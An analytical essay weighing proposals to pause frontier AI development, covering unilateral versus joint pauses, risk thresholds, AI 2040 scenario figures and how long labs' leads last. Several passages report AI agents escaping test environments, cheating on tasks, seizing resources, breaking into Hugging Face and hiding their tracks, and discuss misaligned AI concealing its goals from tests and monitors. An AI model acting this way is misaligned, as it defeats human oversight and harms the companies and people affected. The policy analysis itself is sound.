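OpenAI hadn't tried Irving's plan, so this counts against him less than it seems to. It stopped because something had gone wrong, and in September it said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, whatever its rivals did. A rival can decline to join that kind of pause by saying that its own systems work. It would find it harder to explain why it had turned down an open invitation to pause together.

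Anthropic did some of what a follower would do. After its own models escaped from outside companies' test environments, it moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams and paused non-essential training, the Beijing newspaper reports. The six-week delay came in November. Dearnaley notes that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn to its safety problems, and thinks this may be one reason Anthropic could wait. Amodei describes the delay as a proactive step and mentions no incident behind it. A company that had promised to resume unless its rivals followed would have had to decide whether Anthropic's actions counted as following, with billions of dollars depending on the answer.

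Anthropic's delay resembles Irving's pause in other ways. The company set the terms itself and, in Dearnaley's reading of Amodei's essay, moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. But the delay is due to end in January, and Amodei doesn't offer to extend it if others join, so OpenAI and Google gain nothing by joining.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Archimedes, another commenter on the delay, asks whether it is "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be spending the usual time on the later stages of training. Jacob Young replies that Amodei has announced the delay so publicly that somebody would blow the whistle if it were a cover for racing. The risk of a whistleblower offers some protection against a lie, but less against a generous definition of "pause". Letting the company define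 its own terms, as Irving suggests, makes a pause easier to start but also gives rivals less reason to believe it.

### Whether one company can be credible

In July, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported on experts who go further. They say no single company can credibly slow down on its own, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. The companies want neutral, government-backed guidance, with a way to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. In an earlier debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* made a similar objection, writing that a halt by one company or country "is not credible without assurances" and helps the least responsible developers most.

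A halt can lack credibility because nobody believes the company will stay stopped while it falls behind. Irving avoids this problem by having his company say openly that it will resume. A halt can also lack credibility because nobody can see whether it is happening. The experts' concern about this is reasonable, and Irving's design doesn't remove it.

Outside evaluators could provide the remedy instead of a government. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, who could confirm that the large training runs had stopped. They could also report on rivals that let them in. A company could publish its test for resuming before it paused. For instance, it could say that it would restart on 1 March unless two named competitors had let evaluators confirm a halt. It would then have less room to interpret the evidence in its own favour, and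 rivals would know exactly what they had to do.

Someone still has to act first. In his podcast interview with Reed, Irving said that agreement among fewer than ten people, including company heads and a few national leaders, would probably be enough to slow AI down. He has had little success persuading the company heads, who he said "only want to do the non-unilateral things."

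## The case against pausing now

The company heads who turned Irving down would at least consider stopping together, and Alexander's first choice is a worldwide pause. Nicholas Decker doubts that even a worldwide pause makes sense yet. He sees AI as an ordinary risk that companies can reduce by paying for precautions, rather than as a machine that is bound to kill everyone once it is powerful enough. His sponsor, Mechanize, would lose from a pause, but he says this doesn't affect his views, and readers can check his arguments whether or not it does.

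His economic argument goes beyond the usual worry about losing a lead. Precautions cost money and bring in little. A company with a lead and some market power can charge more than its costs and spend part of the difference on monitoring, but a company whose rivals match its product and undercut its prices has no money left for precautions. If the leaders stop and the others catch up, the leaders lose that extra money.

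The argument that rivals would catch up works only against a pause by the leaders, because a global pause would stop the rivals too. Decker's arguments against a global pause are that the danger is still some way off and that the pause would never end.

### How soon the danger comes

Decker sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years, until about November 2029. An AI that wiped out humanity before then would soon stop running too, because there are far too few robots to operate its power stations and chip factories, so a self-interested AI wouldn't try. He also thinks a sudden takeoff is unlikely. Each new generation of models has needed exponentially more computing power, which doesn't fit the old picture of a program that improves itself into world domination within hours. A slower plot would have to go unnoticed by other AI systems for a long time.

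That leaves hackers or AI systems tricking the great powers into war, and people using AI to make biological weapons. Decker thinks neither is likely. He expects hacking to do billions of dollars of damage, but calls this "a big mess, not the end of civilization".

The point about robots is a good one, but it depends on the AI wanting to survive. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares) and Sabien (2026) describe how swarms of OpenAI's agents worked together in the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and get resources and internet access. Some took "self-sacrificial action". Fear of dying along with its victims wouldn't stop an agent like that. It also wouldn't stop the kind of AI Decker himself considers most likely, one that behaves like a cancer, because a tumour kills its host and dies with it.

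The same events count against his trust in AI monitors. The agents used a public store of software components as a message board, broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide their tracks. In *Why I'm Scared About AI*, jefftk (2026) points out that their developers weren't watching closely enough to notice. Nobody was hurt, so Decker was right about the kind of damage to expect from today's systems. But OpenAI was a leading company with the spare money that is supposed to pay for good monitoring.

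His argument about computing power rules out a takeoff in hours, but not one that takes a year, which is roughly how long it takes in AI 2040's race scenario. Anthropic takes the possibility of a fast loop seriously enough to have a rule about it. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Amodei's promise that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making later models more capable.

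Some insiders also expect trouble much sooner than Decker does. According to the finance newsletter writer Quoth the Raven (2026), in *We May Only Get One Chance To Stop AI*, Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic employee who resigned in September, thinks that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". Both men's dates are guesses, and they refer to different events. AI systems could escape human control in 2027 and not harm anybody until they had enough robots, years later. A pause has to come before people lose the ability to impose one, so even if Decker is right about when AI could kill everyone, he may be wrong about how long people have to act.

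Three years is also a short time to arrange a verified AI pause. The United States and the Soviet Union opened the START talks on nuclear weapons in 1982 and signed a treaty in 1991. So while Decker's timing is an argument against stopping this month, it is also a fairly good argument that governments should be working now on a pause they might need in 2029.

Waiting for the right moment also requires someone to recognise it. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls the ability to track and forecast how dangerous an advance would be "risk evaluation", and treats it as separate from the ability to hold back. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.) Decker's main evidence about this skill is a false alarm from 2019, when OpenAI declined to release its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. That decision looks silly now, and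 he expects people to feel the same one day about a pause over Claude Fable 5.2 or Opus 6. He may be right, but people who misjudge risks can underestimate them as well as overestimate them, and OpenAI's mistake did little harm because it released the full model nine months later.

### When a pause would end

Most people who want a pause want it to last until researchers have solved alignment. Decker replies that nobody will ever know they have, only that disaster hasn't happened yet. He argues that a modern system is too large for humans to inspect without help from other AI systems, which might be scheming with it, and any systems monitoring those might be scheming too. So in his view a call for a pause is "really a call for an AI stop".

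He then compares this with a puzzle from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A visitor to an island sees the locals point at a rabbit and say "gavagai". The word probably means rabbit, but it could refer only to female rabbits or to the rabbit's speed, or the locals could be joking at the visitor's expense. No amount of pointing can prove which explanation is right. People talk to one another anyway, and Decker concludes that they have to be content with communication being "solved enough".

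But if "solved enough" justifies going ahead, it also justifies ending a pause. Regulators approve drugs without proof that they are harmless. Reece notes that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed something similar for AI, with limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, which can change as confidence in safety techniques grows. Decker's comparison is also too comforting. The islanders have little reason to mislead their visitor for years, and a few more rabbits will usually settle the matter. An AI system that wanted to be released would have a strong reason to pass its tests, so more tests might not settle whether it was safe.

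Decker's point is stronger if he means that nobody has agreed how much evidence would be enough. Physicists have faced this question with much smaller risks. According to *Ronak_Mehta's Shortform* (2025), Arthur Compton reportedly wanted the Manhattan Project to go ahead only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below about three in a million. Hans Bethe later denied that there had been any threshold, because ignition was impossible. When people worried that the RHIC particle collider might destroy the Earth, they were assured that the chance was below two in 100 million. The physicist Adrian Kent objected that even this chance, multiplied by the world's population, meant 120 expected deaths.

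No one is close to showing that a superintelligence meets a standard like that. A regulator who insisted on it would be imposing a permanent ban, as Decker fears. This would also support his complaint that executives won't listen to critics who can't be satisfied. He thinks some opponents of AI dislike change or resent successful people, and that no safety evidence would persuade them. People who want AI to go well could answer him by stating in advance what evidence would make them support restarting development.

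### Whether developers would start again

A pause could also become permanent without anybody intending it. In an essay prompted by this fear, wolajacy finds nothing in literature more depressing than a revolution that failed to happen, and expects AI to become one if the world pauses now. Wolajacy argues that only two forces drive AI progress: investment, which works fast but can dry up, and Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, which works slowly. In this view, progress looks exponential because spending has grown so quickly, and the exponential disappears after controlling for spending. Wolajacy cites the market's reaction to the recent crisis over Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as a sign of how easily investors get scared, and concludes that now "may be the best chance we'll ever get".

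Quoth the Raven believes in much the same mechanism and is "kind of praying" that AI valuations crash, which would give everyone some months to think.

Moore's law would continue, which weakens wolajacy's argument. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $10 billion today will cost about $10 million in twenty years, which a medium-sized company could afford. Chips might improve more slowly without AI money to pay for new factories, but the delay would still be a few decades. AI research has already recovered from two winters, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. For the delay to be permanent, as wolajacy's argument requires, a ban would have to stay in place forever or civilisation would have to stop improving its computers.

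Grace finds the fear of never restarting "kind of crazy", though she says she may be missing something. Since forever is a long time, she thinks those who worry about it must believe that today's society is far more capable of acting than any later one, and that leaving the decision to today's society is therefore worth huge sacrifices. If the people of 2060 knew much more about alignment and still chose not to build superintelligence, they might well be right.

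Some past pauses in technology were short, and others lasted decades. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that spliced genes between organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following February, agreed on safety rules, and went back to work. American utilities, by contrast, ordered no new nuclear reactors from 1978 until the late 2000s, although France and later China kept building them. A quick restart is more likely for AI because powerful companies and governments want better AI at least as badly as the biologists wanted their experiments, but the reactor example shows that one country's stop can last a generation.

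The people who have planned a pause in most detail worry more about it ending too early than about it becoming permanent. Lifland thinks an international deal could easily fail within five years, and a deal that fragile is unlikely to last forever.

### Too much regulation or too little

Even if some pauses would last too long, Grace thinks the stakes of over-regulating AI are "minuscule" next to those of under-regulating it. Bad regulation doesn't worry her much either, because it usually slows AI down by accident, which she counts as a kind of over-regulation.

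That last step is too quick, because a clumsy law could slow the careful companies, which obey it, without slowing a secretive or foreign developer. By Decker's reasoning, the careful companies would then have a smaller lead and less money for precautions, and the danger could increase. Grace's comparison is strongest for rules that bind everyone and much weaker for an American law that China ignores.

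### Weighing delay against extinction

Wolajacy inverts the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book: "if no one builds it, everyone dies". Without superintelligence, people will keep dying of the same causes as now, and wolajacy considers never developing it worse than even a moderate risk of extinction. Geoff Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, replies that AI can save lives without being superintelligent. Specialised systems such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are already useful, and people have barely begun to use existing models. A pause would therefore sacrifice less, but specialised systems might never cure ageing.

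In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, the acceptable risk of releasing a powerful system depends on how fast waiting makes it safer and on the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity first. If the risk of release is *r*, each year of waiting cuts it by a fraction *k*, and the yearly chance of destruction from other causes is *b*, then waiting another year raises the chance of survival by about *k* × *r* through a safer release and lowers it by about *b* × (1 − *r*) through the other dangers. These effects are equal when *r* = *b*/(*k* + *b*), so it is better to wait while the risk is above that level and to release the system once it is below.

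In the model's example, the release risk falls by 10% a year and the background extinction risk is 0.1% a year, which gives a threshold of about 1%. People who care mostly about their own survival face a higher yearly chance of death, so they will accept more risk than is best for humanity. The other rows below use the same formula with different assumptions. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and the second row is for the case where superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths. The last two rows add wolajacy's fear and count a permanent stop as being as bad as extinction.

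| What could go wrong during the wait | Yearly chance | Go ahead below this risk, if waiting cuts it by 10% a year | The same, if waiting cuts it by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out from another cause | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| A person alive today dies | 0.75% | 7% | 43% |
| Extinction, or the pause becomes permanent (unlikely) | 1.1% | 10% | 52% |
| Extinction, or the pause becomes permanent (fairly likely) | 5.1% | 34% | 84% |

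Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. At that estimate, he should prefer to wait in every row of the faster column, even if he shared wolajacy's fear of a permanent stop. Someone who puts the risk at 5% should prefer to wait only in the first row. So wolajacy's conclusion is reasonable for someone who thinks the danger is small or expects a pause to achieve very little, but hard to defend for anyone else.

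Decker could accept all of this and still oppose a pause today, because he thinks the next few models carry almost none of the risk. The case for a pause also depends on waiting making a real difference to the risk, which Lifland expects to take many years. If the risk began at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, it would take about ten years to reach 7% and 28 years to reach 1%. By Lifland's own odds, an international deal would probably collapse long before the 28 years were up.

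## How much of the chance of a good outcome lies outside a global pause

If a deal collapses early, the world is back on Alexander's fallback, and he expects that many of the futures that go well will never have a deal. Mowshowitz accepts this. AI 2040's figures allow a rough check. AI 2040 gives a range for how likely the world is to follow each plan, and Lifland estimated how often each plan would avoid a misaligned takeover. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the world follows a plan and avoids a misaligned takeover. The table uses the midpoint of each range.

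| Plan in AI 2040 | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding takeover | Contribution, in percentage points | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 9% | 72% | 6.5 | 18% |
| B: sabotage China | 11.5% | 50% | 5.8 | 16% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 16.5% | 45% | 7.4 | 21% |
| C: burn the lead | 15% | 40% | 6.0 | 17% |
| D: race | 37.5% | 25% | 9.4 | 27% |
| All five | 89.5% | | about 35 | |

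Together, the five plans imply about a 35% chance that humanity avoids takeover, and less than a fifth of that comes from the verified slowdown. The largest share comes from the race, because the authors think a race is so likely.

These figures are only illustrative. The odds of each plan come from five people who disagree, and perhaps none of them would endorse the midpoints. The chances of avoiding takeover are Lifland's alone, and Hamamoto reports that he calls them "rough best guesses". The odds of the plans also add up to only 89.5%. The missing 10.5% includes the shutdown, Plan S, which Alexander counts as a global pause. If the whole 10.5% went to shutdowns that worked as well as the verified slowdown, global pauses would account for a third of the total chance of a good outcome.

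The slowdown accounts for 7% of the total if its probability is 3%, the bottom of the authors' range, and 29% if it is 15%, the top. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a late-July interview with Kokotajlo, give a higher range of 5–20% for the slowdown "or something like it". Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia* lists another interview, in which Kokotajlo explains why he has already changed his estimate. But even at 20%, and with all the missing futures counted as successful shutdowns, global pauses account for only 47% of the total.

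Avoiding takeover also isn't enough for a good outcome, since a president or chief executive could keep control of superintelligence and become a dictator. Vitalik Buterin says some people who fear superintelligence also expect AI to bring political, cyber and biological threats that society needs much more time to adapt to, even if AI never takes over completely. Lifland's separate estimates of a "great future" allow for some of these risks. They put the total chance at about 17.5%, with 22% of that chance coming from the slowdown.

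Alexander's premise therefore holds in every version of the calculation. But not all the futures outside a global pause are examples of his fallback. Burning the lead, the closest match to what he describes, contributes slightly less than the verified slowdown. Adding domestic regulation brings the fallback to 13.4 points, about twice the slowdown's contribution. The rest of the chance outside a pause comes from sabotage, which careful companies can't carry out, and from the race, where success depends heavily on alignment being easy.

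### What one more point is worth

To decide what to do next, a campaigner has to know how much each number would change with extra effort, not just where most of the success comes from.

If a campaign made the verified slowdown one percentage point more likely and the race one point less likely, the chance of avoiding takeover in that 1% of futures would rise from 25% to 72%, and humanity's overall chance would rise by 0.47 points. But the same campaign might also drive careful people out of the leading companies, making domestic regulation and burning the lead less likely to succeed. Those two plans cover 31.5% of futures, so a fall of 1.5 points in each plan's success rate, to 43.5% and 38.5%, would cancel the gain.

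That is a small drop, and an even smaller one, about 0.7 points across all three plans, would be enough if the departures also hurt alignment work in the race. The gain may also be less than 0.47 points, because a government with the political will to sign a treaty would probably have passed domestic rules without one, and replacing a point of domestic regulation with a point of verified slowdown adds only 0.27 points.

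Careful people might also affect which plan the world follows. If nobody in charge wants to burn the lead, the companies race, and each percentage point of probability that moves from burning the lead to racing lowers the chance of success by 0.15 points. In the extreme case, where every future with domestic regulation or a burned lead goes as badly as an ordinary race, the chance of success would fall by about 5.6 points. To make up for that, a campaign would have to raise the chance of the verified slowdown from 9% to about 21%.

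Alexander thinks SURA makes a global pause less likely and the fallback less likely to succeed, so he thinks it lowers the overall chance of a good outcome whatever the exact probabilities. Mowshowitz agrees that SURA would hurt the fallback "if fully executed", but he finds the direction of the effect unclear "on the margin", meaning for one more resignation or one more public demand.

The case for resigning depends on how many people leave. If the departure of every careful employee would lower the chance of a good outcome by 5.6 percentage points, and the damage is proportional, the departure of the first 5% would lower it by about 0.3 points. To justify leaving, they would need to raise the chance of a slowdown by only 0.6 points. The first few resignations may also attract more attention than the hundredth. So Mowshowitz can be right that a few careful employees should quit even if Alexander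 is right that a community shouldn't tell all of them to.

Mowshowitz also thinks most of the work Alexander assigns to one route helps both, though not equally. A politician who understands AI can vote for domestic rules if the treaty fails, and moving one point of probability from the race to domestic regulation adds 0.20 points to the chance of a good outcome. Companies that want to pause together need ways to check on one another, much as governments do. Company leaders who fear misalignment are also more likely to ask for a treaty.

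Irving's reversible pause could also help both routes, because the careful company would invite rivals to stop while moving researchers to alignment. If the pause made a verified slowdown one percentage point more likely and raised the fallback's success rate by half a point, the chance of a good outcome would rise by about 0.63 points, less whatever was lost by delaying the company. Both men could support such a pause without settling their argument about SURA, as long as they agreed the company would lose little of its lead.

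### If alignment is nearly hopeless, or fairly easy

Yudkowsky and Soares would reject Lifland's figures for every plan that races to superintelligence. In *Seth Herd's Shortform*, Herd describes people who put the chance of doom at about 99%. They try to stop all research into human-level AI because that seems the least hopeless option, though they know it probably won't work. Herd calls this "playing to the outs", a card player's term for assuming that the next card will be one of the few that can still win the hand.

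Seth Herd, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, finds it strange that MIRI's leaders disagree so much with almost everyone else who thinks seriously about the risk. He mentions Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano, two long-standing alignment researchers who know the arguments for pessimism but think doom is much less likely than MIRI's leaders do. The disagreement doesn't show who is right, but an outsider who is certain of either view has to explain why well-informed people reject it.

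The next table compares Lifland's figures with two invented sets, which use the same odds of each plan happening but different chances of avoiding takeover. In the first, for someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless in a race, the verified slowdown keeps Lifland's 72% chance of avoiding takeover and every other plan has a 2% chance. In the second, for someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy, the slowdown has a 95% chance, the race 80% and every other plan 85%.

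| | Lifland's figures | Nearly hopeless in a race | Fairly easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall chance of avoiding takeover | 35% | 8% | 75% |
| Share of it from the verified slowdown | 18% | 80% | 11% |
| Gain from moving one point from the race to the slowdown | 0.47 points | 0.70 points | 0.15 points |
| Fall in the fallback's success rate that cancels this gain | 1.5 points | more than the 2 points it has | 0.5 points |

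The pessimist has almost no reason to protect the fallback. Destroying it would lower the chance of a good outcome by about 0.6 percentage points, less than the gain from making a verified slowdown one percentage point more likely. Alexander can't persuade this person with his arithmetic, because they reject the estimates it starts from. A real pessimist might prefer the shutdown because AI 2040's Plan A still ends in superintelligence, but that preference would only strengthen the case for stopping.

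For the optimist, a slight drop in the fallback's success rate cancels the gain from a pause. But the optimist also has little reason to worry about careful people leaving, because he expects even an ordinary race to go well 80% of the time. If all the fallback futures turned into races, the chance of a good outcome would fall by only about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 5.6 under Lifland's figures.

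Alexander's argument is therefore most important if alignment is hard enough for careless companies to fail at it and easy enough for careful ones to succeed. Lifland's estimates make this case fairly likely. As Hamamoto reports, Lifland assumes that safety researchers do about 200 person-years of work in the race and a million under the verified slowdown, with 200,000 times as much computing power, yet puts the chance of avoiding takeover at 25% in the race and only 72% in the slowdown. If anything that works in the race would also work in the slowdown, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that a hurried effort is enough, a 28% chance that even an enormous one isn't, and a 47% chance that the result depends on how much work people do and how well they do it. Burning the lead raises the chance of avoiding takeover by 15 of those 47 points, and domestic regulation raises it by 20.

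Extra time explains very little of the first improvement, since Lifland estimates that takeoff lasts about a year if companies race and about 1.1 years if the leading company burns its lead. Five extra weeks could hardly add 15 points unless the company also works much harder on safety than a racing company would. This supports Alexander's view that it matters who is in charge, though it might also mean that companies willing to burn their lead were already more careful.

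Kokotajlo and Greenblatt, who co-wrote AI 2040, both think that burning the lead would raise the chance of avoiding takeover by 20 to 25 percentage points compared with the race. Kokotajlo puts the chance at about 10% in the race and about 30% with burning the lead, while Greenblatt puts it at 55% and 80%. Their figures for the race rest on looser assumptions than those for burning the lead. They also disagree about the verified slowdown, which Kokotajlo expects to add at least another 40 points and Greenblatt expects to add almost nothing.

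Someone who can't choose between Lifland's figures and the pessimist's can average them. With equal weight on each, the plans other than the verified slowdown still account for 70% of the chance of success. But each percentage point added to the chance of a slowdown raises the chance of success by about 0.59 points on average. Damage to the fallback matters only if Lifland is right, and in that case the fallback's success rate would have to fall by almost four points, instead of 1.5, to cancel the gain. An uncertain person can therefore accept Alexander's premise and still tolerate much more damage to the fallback than Alexander would. Mowshowitz, who says he is very uncertain about alignment, is in roughly this position.

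### Whether alignment can be done quickly

The fallback gives researchers months rather than years. Kokotajlo expects alignment to take more than a year, and probably much longer. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, he argues that a clever, misaligned AI might realise it was misaligned and hide this until it no longer needed to. Researchers would then lack fast, reliable feedback, because the worst failures wouldn't appear in tests. Developers will also change their methods several times before they reach superintelligence, and may have to halt and redo training runs. Some precautions will themselves take time.

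Luisa Rodriguez asked why companies couldn't learn from each incident, as OpenAI presumably would from its agents' attack on Hugging Face. That incident shows how slow this can be. Yudkowsky and colleagues recount that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and attacked other companies in July. OpenAI admitted it at the end of July, and outsiders didn't learn until August that the problem was much worse than the company had implied. OpenAI may have known more than it disclosed, but the three months from May to August are most of the time that many versions of the fallback allow.

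Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in ten years on their own. He thinks they could plausibly do it in a few years with the help of a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each as capable as a human and thinking a hundred times faster. So he and Alexander both rely on AI labour, but they differ over how soon people could trust it. Overall, Kokotajlo thinks humanity won't solve these problems in time.

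AI labour will probably help most where people can check the results. Vitalik Buterin notes that AI went from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, and a computer can check a proof line by line. Some alignment work can also be checked. If researchers can measure a failure, such as a model's habit of flattering users, AI agents can try many fixes and keep whatever improves the score.

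Nobody can measure whether a superintelligence has hidden goals, or check a plan for aligning one the way a computer checks a proof. A method that makes a small model more honest might also train a much more capable model to deceive people in ways that the honesty score misses.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could delay a rushed project. Suppose AI researchers produce 100 proposals, ten of them sound, and a human judge classifies each one correctly 80% of the time. The judge accepts eight sound proposals and 18 unsound ones, so only 31% of the accepted proposals are sound. If the judge is right 60% of the time, that falls to 14%. Producing more proposals doesn't improve either percentage. Careful follow-up experiments would, but they take time the fallback lacks. AI agents could run some of them quickly, though only for problems that they can test safely.

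Whether the pessimist's or the optimist's figures are more believable therefore depends partly on how much of alignment people can measure. The optimist's 80% chance of a good outcome in an ordinary race is easier to believe if tests reveal most of the dangerous failures, and the pessimist's 2% is easier to believe if the decisive ones stay hidden, as Kokotajlo fears they might.

### Dividing people and money between the two

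Donors and researchers have to decide before anybody knows which figures are right. Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated how to choose in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* They exchanged statements privately and revised them in response to each other until both were ready to publish. They write that Alexander's essay "scooped" them a little, since they had been working on theirs for a long time. They hadn't agreed when they debated another question this way, but this time each convinced the other on many points and their positions "converged a lot".

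Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026) is a satirical summary written by an AI. Its jokes oversimplify the reasoning, but the main points are clear enough. One side thinks donors undervalue activism to slow AI down, because the companies move faster than society can respond, and would shift some money towards it. Ralph Nader, for example, never worked on car technology, but his 1965 book about dangerous cars helped bring about American safety laws. The other side thinks such broad arguments can't settle the matter because so much depends on the particular project, so it offers simple mathematical models and a spreadsheet for readers' own estimates. Both sides recommend urgent work on alignment and slowdown, along with better models for choosing between them.

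Slowing AI development can look more effective than doing alignment research. A researcher who has *n* years before AI becomes dangerous can do *n* years of alignment work. If that person instead delayed the danger by *m* years, all *p* alignment researchers would gain *m* years each, so the delay would produce more research whenever *m* × *p* is greater than *n*. With 1,000 researchers and three years left, a delay of about one day would match the three years of work that one researcher could do.

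But very few people can delay AI by even a day. The formula also applies only to a delay of the whole field, because slowing one careful company gives nobody extra time if a rival reaches dangerous AI on the original date. And it gives every year of research equal value, whereas Alexander expects the last months before superintelligence to be worth much more. The formula is therefore a much clearer argument for a global pause than for a resignation.

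According to Barlark, the exchange also covers whether some alignment work does more harm than good. If researchers remove the visible signs of misalignment, there will be fewer warning shots (failures serious enough to frighten people but not to kill everyone), and the world may become less cautious. But the exchange also compares refusing to do the work until the warnings arrive, then rushing to finish it, to playing chicken with the headlights off. The fallback would depend on that rushed work succeeding.

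One suggestion in the exchange is that, ideally, fewer than 5% of the companies' alignment staff would quit publicly, along with a larger share of the people who make the models more capable. If all the worried employees left, only the optimists would remain. The 5% is a guess, but it is consistent with the arithmetic for early departures. It conflicts with SURA as Alexander defines it, under which alignment staff should leave too, but it also allows more public resignations than his essay would encourage.

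One of the two has a different top priority: finding out whether today's alignment results predict anything about superhuman systems. At present, people mostly guess. If methods that work on small models kept working as the models grew, estimates of a hurried effort's chances should move towards Greenblatt's. If they stopped working above some level of ability, Yudkowsky's pessimism would look much more reasonable, and Alexander would have less of a fallback to protect.

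## Whether safety-minded companies would spend their lead on safety

Even if careful work can solve alignment, someone has to do it in time. Alexander's fallback works only if a careful company is in the lead, is far enough ahead for stopping to be useful, and then stops when it would gain the most from continuing.

In late 2026 Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, held a narrow lead. In October its Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first place with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests of AI models (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). A later issue reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record by 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). People who think Anthropic is the right company to lead had the result they wanted, but one good release from OpenAI could change that.

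### How long the leads are

Amodei estimates, in a passage StanislavKrym quotes, that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Public test scores fit the claim about American companies. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the same score on Epoch's index by 23 October, less than eight weeks later.

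The gap to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, is longer. The best of them are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, and puts the gap at about 4.4 months. Open models are further behind at hacking, which matters more for safety than most skills. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open model scores where closed models did six or seven months earlier.

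In the last column of the table, a company is assumed to keep a third of its lead in reserve in case it misjudges its rivals. The one-third figure is a guess.

| Nearest rival outside the pause | Estimated gap | Time left for alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Google, if Anthropic pauses alone | under 8 weeks | about 5 weeks |
| Best open-weight model, general ability | about 3 months | 2 months |
| Best open-weight models, long tasks | 4.4 months | 3 months |
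| Best open-weight model, hacking | 6 to 7 months | 4 to 5 months |
| Chinese developers, at the top of Amodei's range | 12 months | 8 months |

Only the first row describes a company acting alone. The others require Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to stop together, with nobody else close behind. The joint pause Alexander prefers is so important to his plan because it turns a lead of weeks into one of months.

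The real leads could be longer or shorter than these. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Followers also depend partly on the leader, since they can train their models on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. Dearnaley, commenting on the training delay, thinks American companies have made this much harder for Chinese ones. A company that paused and kept its newest model private would make it harder still. But a thief who copied the model's weights would end the lead immediately. The most useful thing Anthropic did for the fallback this autumn may have been to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, a figure Amodei gave in November.

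Two months of work by 300 researchers comes to 50 person-years. If 10,000 copies of an AI system joined them, each working at human speed, they would add nearly 1,700 more. But some tasks can't be sped up by adding workers. Anthropic set aside at least six weeks to improve security and alignment before it began training its next model. A two-month pause would allow about one such round of work, with little time left to find out whether it had succeeded.

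Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, but no row of the table gives a full year. Lifland wants many years of slowdown and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence, even with help from AI systems. A joint pause would leave two to eight months, which is within Greenblatt's estimate of two to nine months for a company spending its lead on safety, but Anthropic alone would fall short of that range. In Greenblatt's version, the company also has to prepare only a rough handoff to AI systems.

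#### China

People who oppose a slowdown often say that China would overtake the United States. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. The distribution of computing power supports their view. Bogaart and colleagues report an estimate that about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China.

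The main obstacle to an American company pausing for a month or two is its American rivals, which are closer behind it than China is. But no estimate puts the US lead over China at several years, so China could catch up during a pause that long. Competition with China is therefore a weak argument against the short pause in Alexander's Plan C and a much stronger one against a long American halt without a treaty.

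### What the companies have proposed

When others proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei wondered what anybody would do with the time, since the models were too weak to show the behaviour that worried people. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he had changed his mind, because AI systems had begun to speed up AI research noticeably over the summer and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the whole internet.

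His September essay proposes three steps:

- Frontier companies take in embedded evaluators, so that somebody can check what they promise.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the plan. Karpf is less impressed, and asks why the industry should police itself at all. A coordinated slowdown tends to suit whoever is ahead, and he notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it down, and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

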